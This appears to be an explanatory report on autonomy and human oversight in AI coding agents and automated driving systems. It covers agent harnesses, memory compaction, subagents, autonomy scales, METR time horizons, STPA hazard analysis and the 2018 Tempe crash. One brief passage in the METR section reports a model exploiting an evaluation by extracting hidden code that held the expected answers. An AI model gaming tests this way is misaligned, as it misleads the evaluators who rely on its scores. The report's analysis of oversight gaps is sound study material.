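# Autonomy and oversight when AI models are built into software and vehicles

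## How models are built into software and vehicles

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output. A language model turns text into more text, and a vision model turns an image into labels or positions for the things in it. These outputs change nothing in the world until other software acts on them by running a command, sending a message or turning a steering wheel. Companies now sell products that do this with little supervision, from coding assistants that edit and test programs to driverless taxis.

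The autonomy of a product with an AI model built into it is how far the product acts without a person deciding, approving or standing ready to correct it. Oversight is the means by which people can know what the product is doing and change or stop it in time. Anyone who builds or judges the product needs to know both, and cannot determine either from the model alone, because both depend on what the builder has connected the model to.

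A component, such as a language model, a database or a brake controller, is one part of a larger system. The system consists of its components and the design that connects them. Chen, Ye and Wang (2026), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write this as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the other components and D the design. D is easy to overlook because systems with different designs can have the same components. For example, one builder can have a model draft messages for a person to send, and another can have the same model send them automatically through the same email program.

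The email example also shows the difference between capability, which is what a model or system can do if allowed, and authority, which is what the surrounding system permits the model to do. A model that can write a correct command for deleting a database has that capability even if no program will ever run the command. *How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for people who build on its Claude AI models, makes the same distinction. Claude selects which tools to call, and the builder controls whether those calls run. Switching to a stronger model raises capability without changing authority, though the stronger model may get much more done with the same permissions.

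### One cycle of a software agent

A software agent is a language model in a harness that lets it take actions in a loop towards a goal. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it input, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Some engineers call it a scaffold. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven such systems, mostly coding agents, and found that they vary widely in size. The core of mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline, has about 100 lines of code, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has about 1.1 million.

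In spring 2026, mini-SWE-agent scored 74% or more on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bug reports, and Codex scored 69.1%. The two used different models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the harness, the software around the model. They do suggest that the agent loop needs very little code, and *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints a complete one in 18 lines. Most of the code in commercial products handles permissions, error recovery, user interfaces and extensions, so anyone judging such a system has to examine those parts.

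*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a user's request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file through Codex. The harness first assembles the input: standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders Codex may write to and when it must ask the user, the current directory, and finally the user's request. It sends all of this to the model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the tool is the command line and the argument is a command to print the README.

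At this point the model has only produced text in a fixed format. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the earlier input, and sends it all back to the model. The model produces another call, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which the user sees as the reply.

That reply can be a poor guide to what happened. As Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the set of files it changed, and hundreds of tool calls can precede a single closing message. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) write the agent as pseudocode with two nested loops. The outer loop waits for a message from the user. The inner loop calls the model, runs the tools and calls the model again, without waiting for the user. It ends when the model's output has no tool call, so in this basic form the model's output determines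 when the user can next respond.

Builders can add other exits. Anthropic's kit has a cap on the number of tool-using rounds and a cap on spending, and both are off unless the builder sets them. In its worked example, an agent told to fix failing tests runs the tests in the first round and finds three failures, reads two files in the second, and edits the code and reruns the tests in the third. A cap of two would have stopped it before it changed anything. (Anthropic calls each of these rounds a turn. OpenAI uses "turn" for the whole journey from the user's message to the reply, so a "turn limit" needs a definition before anyone relies on it.)

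The harness can also check a tool call before running it. The builder can list which tools run without approval, which need approval, and which never run. The builder can also add a runtime check, which is separate code that inspects each proposed action and can reject it. The harness returns a rejection to the model as the result of the call, and the run continues. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

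These checks may also cover less than a user would assume. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox these added tools, which have to supply their own guardrails. The limits on what the model can do therefore vary from tool to tool within a single session.

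### Memory, subagents and scheduled runs

The simple loop leaves a record that a person with enough time could read in full. Three common additions make it harder to tell from that record what the agent is doing.

Every long task needs memory. Each model has a context window, the largest input it can take at once, and the history of a long session outgrows it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a source-code study of 13 coding agents, found that only one, mini-SWE-agent, has no way of handling this and crashes when the window is full. The others shorten the history. Most often the harness has a model summarise the older messages and then carries on from the summary, a step called compaction. The full log stays in storage, but Tirmazi and colleagues point out that later calls to the model no longer include what the summary left out. Going back to the log each time would be too slow and expensive.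 They calculate that summarising a history of 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) afresh would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes for each query.

Tirmazi and colleagues tested how much compaction loses by placing 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and specifying that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses, and a control experiment traced the errors to the compaction step. Few things are harder to preserve in a summary than a list of 15,000 arbitrary items, so a handful of project rules should fare better. Still, Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive, and it advises builders to put lasting rules in a file that the harness includes in every request.

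An overseer reading the log can therefore see an instruction near the top that the model stopped receiving hours ago. Codex's compacted history also includes an encrypted item, so the user cannot read everything that replaced the original conversation.

Many harnesses also keep notes from one session to the next. Barbaste and colleagues compare them by who writes the notes and who reviews them. In Codex, a background process extracts notes from recent sessions and another agent merges them, with no approval step. Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent, is the only one of the eleven systems that holds extracted notes in an inbox until the user accepts them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes notes for itself by default in sessions on the user's own machine, and the harness loads up to 200 lines of their index at the start of each later session. The notes are text files that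 the user can open, edit or delete. Few users will do that unprompted, so a note from last month that nobody has read may cause an odd choice today. A note that forbids an action doesn't prevent it, because the harness supplies notes to the model only as context. A builder who needs to block an action has to use a check in the harness.

A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts through a tool call, usually to handle one piece of the work. It normally starts without the main conversation, so it receives a restriction the user gave in chat only if the main agent copies that restriction into the assignment. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a subagent may read dozens of files and run many commands, but only its final message returns to the main agent, which may summarise that message again in its reply to the user. The steps in between appear in the message stream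 with a label tying them to the subagent, so a builder who logs them can reconstruct the work, though most of the sample programs in the same documentation print only the final result.

Subagents run in the background by default. Barbaste and colleagues found that in the March 2026 source of Claude Code, the harness automatically refused any action by a background subagent that would normally prompt the user. This is cautious, but it means the user gets no prompt showing that the subagent attempted the action.

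Scheduled or automatically triggered runs can also start without a person present. Anthropic lets users save a prompt that runs on its servers at set times, when another program calls it, or when something happens in a code repository, even if the user's laptop is closed. In one suggested use, a monitoring tool starts a run when it detects a jump in errors. The agent investigates and proposes a fix, and the engineer on call first gets involved when reviewing that proposal.

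Nobody is present during a scheduled run to approve each step, so a second model normally allows or blocks the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. The run still stops and waits for an answer at some actions and after repeated blocks. It can use every outside service the user has connected, except those the user removes. Whatever the agent does in those services appears under the user's name, so a colleague who gets a message from the run cannot tell from the sender's name that no person wrote it. Anthropic explains that "Succeeded" in the list of past runs means only that the session ended without a reported failure. To find blocked requests and unfinished work, someone has to open the transcript.

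### One cycle of a driving system

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. Driver assistance can also steer and brake, but a human must supervise it. The classic design divides each cycle into stages, and a left turn across oncoming traffic shows what each does.

A perception model turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions of two oncoming cars, a pedestrian at the kerb and the edges of the lanes. The prediction stage then estimates where the cars and pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software*, a journalist's explainer from 2024, uses a similar scene to show why prediction is hard. When a car is turning across the path of two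 oncoming cars, the first may slow to let it through, or keep going while the second yields, and what each driver does depends on what the others do. The planning stage chooses a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at every point along it. The control stage converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. By then the scene has changed, and the cycle starts again with new sensor data.

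Each handover between stages loses some information. A conventional perception stage might pass on a pedestrian as a labeled box. Understanding AI notes that the box leaves out whether she is looking at her phone, hailing a taxi or pushing a stroller, any of which might help predict her next move. However, an engineer can read the box and check it against the video.

### Modular, end-to-end and compound designs

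Much of the debate over how to build driving systems is about this trade-off between rich information and readable information. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes four options. Agarwal directs onboard autonomy at General Motors (GM), which builds the fourth.

| Design | What passes between the parts | What an engineer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Readable objects, forecasts and planned paths | Every stage, separately |
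| End-to-end | Only learned numbers, inside one network that runs from sensors to trajectory or control | The sensor data going in and the driving that comes out |
| End-to-end with guardrails | The same, followed by rules about physics and traffic law | Input, output and the rules |
| Compound | Learned numbers together with readable objects and maps, then rules applied to the trajectory | The objects, the maps and the rules, but not the learned numbers |

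According to Agarwal, modular systems need relatively little data and let engineers validate each part separately, but they adapt badly to new places and rare situations. End-to-end systems improve with more data but are hard to explain, debug or certify. Guardrails make an end-to-end system safer, but they don't make its internal workings easier to understand.

"End-to-end" is a confusing term because it can also describe a way of training, in which an error in the final output is used to adjust every part of the system at once. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, trained perception and prediction together this way in research from 2024. According to Understanding AI, the perception network learned to describe each object with a long list of numbers that was useful to the prediction network but meaningless to a human reader. Ordinary code still divided the scene into separate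 objects with boxes around them. End-to-end training therefore doesn't by itself make a system a black box, which also depends on what readable output remains and whether the planner uses it.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a design with two routes from sensors to decisions. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for quick reactions, and outputs detected objects and learned numerical representations. A slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together, works from camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini so that general knowledge could help with rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or go another way. Both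 routes feed a shared decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates the car's own trajectory. A separate onboard layer then checks that trajectory.

Waymo's full-size models are too large to run in a car, so the company uses them as teachers to train smaller models with the same overall structure, and the smaller models do the driving. An engineer who studies a teacher model is therefore studying a different model from the one that drives the car.

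GM's design is similar in outline. Shared encoders process the sensor data, and decoders turn some of the result into maps and tracks of moving objects that people can read. The trajectory generator receives both these readable outputs and the learned numbers. Guardrails then act on the trajectory, using physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal presents this as one system from which GM can derive products ranging from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, each exposing a different share of the system's capability.

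Both descriptions come from the companies that make the systems. Waymo's post does not say how often the onboard check rejects trajectories, or how much weight the decoder gives the vision-language model. Agarwal's article argues for the compound design but reports no measurements of it. The designs themselves also limit the makers' claims about readability. Because the planner receives learned numbers alongside the readable objects, the list of objects can be entirely correct and still not explain why the car chose its path.

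Independent research gives some support to the way Waymo says it uses its vision-language model. In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) gave a research planner a vision-language model's numerical summary of the whole scene, but this did not make the planner's trajectories more accurate. Plain-language instructions, like those a passenger might give, did suppress rare but severe planning errors. Greer and colleagues conclude that such models help most when they express risk, intent or constraints, and the burning-vehicle signal is an output of that kind.

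A language model can also be too slow to run at the planner's rate. Greer and colleagues point to a design called AsyncDriver, which lets the model run more slowly while the planner keeps cycling. The drawback is that the model's guidance is based on the road as it was a moment earlier.

### Time to act and range of action

A harness can hold a tool call until someone answers, and the delay usually does no harm. A car in the middle of a junction has to act within fractions of a second, and even braking or hesitating is a move that other drivers must react to. People also can't undo a collision, but they can undo many ordinary mistakes made by a software agent. Barbaste and colleagues describe a coding agent, OpenCode, that saves a snapshot of the project at every step so that a user can restore the files along with the conversation, though this won't recall a sent email.

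A software agent can do far more kinds of things than a driving system. A driving system outputs a trajectory, which another component can compare with the edge of the road and the distance to the nearest object. A coding agent's output is less constrained. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in Claude Code and only one in mini-SWE-agent, but that one is a command line, through which a model can delete files, install programs or upload data wherever the user's account and network allow. Checking the form of a command is often not enough to tell whether it is safe, because the same line that clears out a temporary folder can erase the only copy of someone's data if it runs in another directory.

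## Establishing how much autonomy the whole system has

Most products have more autonomy in some functions than in others. A coding agent may be free to edit files, need approval to install a package, and be unable to release code to customers. A rating should therefore assess each function separately, covering what the system can do, what its permissions allow, and who is monitoring it and able to intervene.

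A person can monitor a system without being able to intervene, or be able to intervene without monitoring it. An engineer who reads the log at nine in the morning learns what the agent did at two, too late to stop it. An engineer who has a stop button but has gone to bed doesn't know there is a reason to press it.

The answers can differ even when the model is the same, as with the two ways of setting up an email program. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five ways of running an agent with the same model, tools, computer and user request. They range from an agent that waits for instructions to one that the user can only switch off. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, whereas *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. That capacity is worth measuring, but an assessor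 can't tell from it whether a particular company has assigned anyone to watch the agent.

The answers can also go out of date without any change to the model. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose owner tested and authorised it under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can invalidate those assumptions while the model, tools and credentials stay the same. The owner might then lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade, or limit it to making recommendations. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the conditions it assumes.

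### The SAE driving levels

The best-known scale of autonomy is for cars. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes it as J3016, and ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is the equivalent international text. The levels divide up the real-time work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. The operating domain is the conditions in which the builder designed the system to work, such as dense traffic on a freeway or the streets of one city centre.

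| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
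| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a human could reasonably drive |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who watches the road. A Level 2 system can steer and brake for an hour, but the driver still has to notice something falling off the truck ahead. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), committee chair Barbara Wendling rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus" because a driver either has to pay attention or doesn't. Her example was GM's Super Cruise, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel but was still Level 2 because it did not guarantee a warning every time something went wrong.

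The step from Level 3 to Level 4 changes who deals with a failure. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks a person to take over. It may be able to pull onto the shoulder by itself, but on a bridge with no shoulder it may need the person. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own, which is a stable state, usually a safe stop, for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip.

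An SAE level applies to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can be at Level 3 on the freeway and Level 0 on the street after the exit. The level also describes the role the design gives each party, regardless of what they actually do. Under the standard, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The level therefore shows who is supposed to be watching the road, but an assessor needs other evidence to find out whether anyone is actually watching it.

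### The five levels for software agents

Feng and colleagues define each level of autonomy by the role left to the user, and illustrate it with a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and finds the reports while the agent suggests search terms or writes summaries on request. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares a plan with the agent, divides the work with it, and can take over any of its tasks at any time. At Level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who answers questions about direction and can pause the work or request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.

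At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs sign-off for a consequential action. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

These levels don't match SAE's. A Level 4 agent stops for a person's approval at certain points, whereas a Level 4 car must handle its own failures. Even among software agents, "Level 5" can mean different things. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the scale for regulated work such as public administration, and its Level 5 observer can intervene while the agent is working. Anyone who sees "Level 5" in a product description should ask what the stop control does.

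Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they add a user who only approves or rejects, then one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level. The result depends on whether the testers leave the agent's approval prompts on. With the prompts off, they measure how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it.

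### Agency is a separate scale

Feng and colleagues count how much damage an agent's actions can do as part of its agency, not its autonomy. Agency depends on the tools the agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background and nobody checks the sums.

Safin and Balta turn agency into a five-level scale of reach and reversibility:

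1. The model works only on text that someone supplies.
2. It also has safe local tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as a draft case note.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or final legal filings.

Reversibility depends on the action itself, so a manager's approval of a payment doesn't make the money easier to recover. How much agency an agent has depends on its permissions as well as its tools. If the harness rejects every payment, having a payment tool adds nothing to the agent's agency.

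Feng and colleagues treat the two scales as independent. Safin and Balta reply that a designer can't set them independently in practice, because less human checking means fewer errors get corrected, so the agent needs tighter limits to stay reliable. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries on an internal dashboard can run almost unattended, while one that updates official records may be acceptable if an official triggers each step. Safin and Balta see the highest barriers for systems that combine little human checking with loose limits, such as an agent that completes a contract filing from start to finish. Their chart of equally workable combinations is a sketch without data, so a builder can't use it to find a safe limit.

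### One language model in four products

Suppose a company uses the same language model in four products. The autonomy column uses the scale from Feng and colleagues, and the agency column uses the one from Safin and Balta.

| Product | What the system can do | What the person does | Autonomy | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Write text | Reads the reply and does everything else | 1 | 1 |
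| Command-drafting tool | Write commands | Reads each command and runs it | 1 | 1 |
| Agent that needs approval | Run commands | Approves the consequential ones | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Overnight agent with deployment rights | Change code and release it to customers | Reads the log in the morning | 5 | 5 |

The chat window and the drafting tool get the same ratings, although a drafting tool user in a hurry may run a command without reading it. Adding a "Run" button would raise the drafting tool's agency to 4 or 5, but its autonomy would stay at 1 because the user would still start every action.

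The rating of the agent that needs approval depends on which commands the user must approve. If the user must approve every command, the agent has less autonomy than its rating of 4 suggests. Feng and colleagues use a capable agent that must consult its user before every action as an example of low autonomy.

A builder should rate the overnight agent by the worst release its permissions allow. Engineers can often restore the previous version of a program within minutes, which would put a release at agency level 4. But restoring the program doesn't undo the damage if the release deletes customers' records or sends them wrong invoices. Level 5 assumes that an observer can press the off-switch, and there may be no observer at two in the morning. The same agent would deserve a lower autonomy rating if it ran in the afternoon with an engineer watching and able to redirect it.

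### One perception model in three driving features

A carmaker could likewise use one perception model for emergency braking, lane keeping and a robotaxi. When a collision is imminent, automatic emergency braking brakes hard without asking anyone, because there is no time. Yet a car with no other automation is at Level 0, because the SAE levels cover only sustained driving and emergency braking is momentary. SAE's public chart, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), groups emergency braking with blind-spot warnings. A low SAE level therefore doesn't mean that a person approves everything the car does.

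"Lane keeping" can refer to two different features. One nudges the car back from the lane marking and, because it acts only momentarily, is also outside the scale. The other steers continuously to keep the car in the centre of the lane. This is Level 1, or Level 2 if the system also controls speed, and the driver has to watch the road throughout. In the robotaxi, the perception model is part of a Level 4 system with no driver.

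If the model fails to detect a cyclist, a driver using emergency braking or lane centring should see the cyclist and brake. In the robotaxi, nobody in the vehicle has that job, so another sensor or component has to make up for the error. An error rate that is tolerable in a driver's aid can therefore be unacceptable in a robotaxi. False alarms are different, because emergency braking can stop the car for a shadow before the driver can intervene.

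### Remote helpers and approving agents

In 2021, Wendling considered a driverless car that can pass a double-parked van only by crossing a double yellow line. If a remote person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, the person is giving remote assistance, and Wendling puts the car at Level 4. If the person steers the car with a joystick, that is remote driving, and she puts it at Level 3. Industry guidance from AVSC also describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control.

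A car that asks only for confirmation and then passes the van by itself is still at Level 4, but its functions differ in how much autonomy they have. A person approves the decision to cross the line, but nobody approves the steering or watches for oncoming traffic for it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, limits remote assistance to information or advice, and counts a safety-critical intervention in how the vehicle drives as remote driving. An assessor can apply this distinction by asking what happens if the helper's answer is late or wrong. If the car waits safely for a late answer and still yields to an oncoming truck after a wrong one, the helper is advising it. If the car needs a prompt and correct answer to avoid a collision, the helper is doing part of the driving, whatever the company calls the job.

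A car that a remote person may steer at low speed is harder to classify. By Wendling's account, it is Level 3, but ISO (2025) covers remote driving "under very limited conditions" in a standard for low-speed vehicles that operate at Level 4 on predefined routes. The ISO/SAE definitions suggest a way to reconcile the two. They allow a Level 4 car to hand over to a remote driver after a failure, provided the car could also have reached a minimal risk condition alone. The useful test is whether the car would always bring itself to a safe stop if the connection were cut. If so, it is at Level 4 whenever it drives itself, and it has a separate mode in which the remote person is the driver. If it needs that person to stop safely, it is at Level 3.

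A design that lets a remote operator drive the vehicle can fit a technical standard for Level 4 and still fall outside a legal category. According to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, EU rules for fully automated vehicles provide that a remote intervention operator "shall not drive" the vehicle.

The last case is an agent whose work another agent approves. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be an AI, so the working agent could be at Level 4 with an AI approver. However, they define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which would exclude an agent that only reviews the work. A builder who wants to know how far the system acts without people should treat both agents as one system and look for a person outside it. If that person can only read a log and switch the pair off, the pair is at Level 5.

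Safin and Balta similarly class delegation to a subagent as raising autonomy, because the subagent replaces a person who would have handled that step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member. The reviewing agent may still catch errors, in which case it should be listed as a runtime check and not counted as human oversight.

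### Measured capability and granted autonomy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of capability. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals did tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR recorded how long they took. It then ran each AI model on the same tasks, six times per task, and fitted a curve for the chance of success:

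p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and METR estimates a and b separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p equals one half, so t = e^(a/b). GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

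Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, partly because too few long tasks have known human times. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them. Cheating also makes the values less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators counted runs in which the model exploited the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

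Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend than in the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and finds that the estimated doubling time moves by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

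*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, dated November 20. It adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with automatically checkable answers, but when they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. METR (2026) made a similar qualification when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

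None of these figures shows how long an agent may run without a person. METR warns against reading them that way, because the horizon measures a task's difficulty in human hours, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. Researchers need usage records, like those Anthropic has studied, to learn how long people leave agents alone. A model with a 12-hour horizon that can't run commands from its chat window has less autonomy than a much weaker model that sorts invoices every night with nobody watching.

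The horizon is also a poor guide to how much autonomy to grant, because a 50% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A builder needs to know which group the product's own tasks fall into. METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

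### What a single level hides

Critics of autonomy levels can object that one number hides the differences between a product's functions. Shajari makes this problem precise with a rule for comparing sets of permissions, in which set A is contained in set B if A is no more permissive than B in any respect. Some sets can't be ranked this way. For example, one agent may spend $500 but not email customers, while another may email customers but not spend anything. A single scale has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal, and either choice loses information that an overseer needs.

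Liu and colleagues respond by scoring twelve properties separately, among them autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data, from 1 for low risk to 3 for high. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages about 1.17, which would look like low risk. Their rule still puts it in the highest tier, because one severe weakness is enough to cause harm. They demonstrate the method on an illustrative example, which can't establish that the tiers predict accidents.

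The argument for levels is that they allocate duties. A person in a driver's seat needs to know whether to watch the road, and twelve scores would not make that clearer. Wendling calls the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 "a very bright line" for this reason, and she warns that a company selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3 risks serious liability. Liu and colleagues also use levels, placing any agent at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale straight into their own top tier, whose controls include third-party validation. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. Changing any of these would require renewing the certificate.

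Both sides have a point, and SAE's practice of rating each feature separately accommodates both. The builder of a coding agent could likewise record that the agent edits files without asking and a named engineer reviews the changes before release, that it installs packages only after the user approves, and that it has no permission to release code. Each entry specifies a job for someone, which a single "Level 4" rating for the whole product would not do.

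## Finding hazards that arise between the components

Rating each function separately shows who is responsible for what, but not what can happen when the functions interact. A car rental company in Washington state once fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion of the boats triggered the device, although both the device and the ferries were working as intended. The cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

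In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this case to explain why engineers need a way to find hazards when no component has failed. With older methods such as fault tree analysis, engineers look for failures of individual parts and combine them into chains of events. This works if each part behaves the same way in the system as it does alone, which is often untrue of software and people. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem, so engineers identify who can give which commands and on what information. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every accident scenario the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. However, Leveson devised the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence.

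### The four steps of STPA

An analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes the people affected would not accept, such as a death or the destruction of customers' records. The analyst works back from these to hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable. For a car, one hazard is being too close to a person to stop in time. Brake failure is a possible cause of that hazard, but an analyst who starts from brake failure may overlook cases in which the brakes work and nobody applies them. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the car must always keep enough distance to stop.

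The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command, which may not be carried out. Each controller also has a process model, which is its information about the state of whatever it controls, and this can be wrong. On the Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs produced false signals in the touchdown sensors as they unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

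In the third step, the analyst takes each command in turn and asks whether harm could follow if the controller:

- doesn't give the command;
- gives it when it is dangerous, or with the wrong strength or direction;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

Whether an action is dangerous depends on the circumstances, so the analyst has to record them. For example, automatic braking is necessary when an aircraft lands but dangerous when it takes off. The analyst keeps a dangerous action on the list even if there is a backup, because the backup may fail.

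In the last step, the analyst traces the causes of each unsafe command. The controller may have late or false feedback, a bad decision rule, or a broken part. The analyst also looks for reasons a safe command might have no effect, such as another controller overriding it. Beginners can get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for writing these causes up as scenarios and finding gaps in them.

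In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They point out that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. The method leaves a written record of the analysts' judgements that others can challenge, but it can't guarantee a complete list of hazards.

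### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system still in development, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman.

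| Seconds before impact | System's classification | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
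| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Judges a collision imminent and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the prediction kept changing. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it treated the woman as something that had just appeared, even though she was crossing the road the whole time.

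Classifying her correctly would have helped only partly, because the design did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The lack of braking was also part of the design. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

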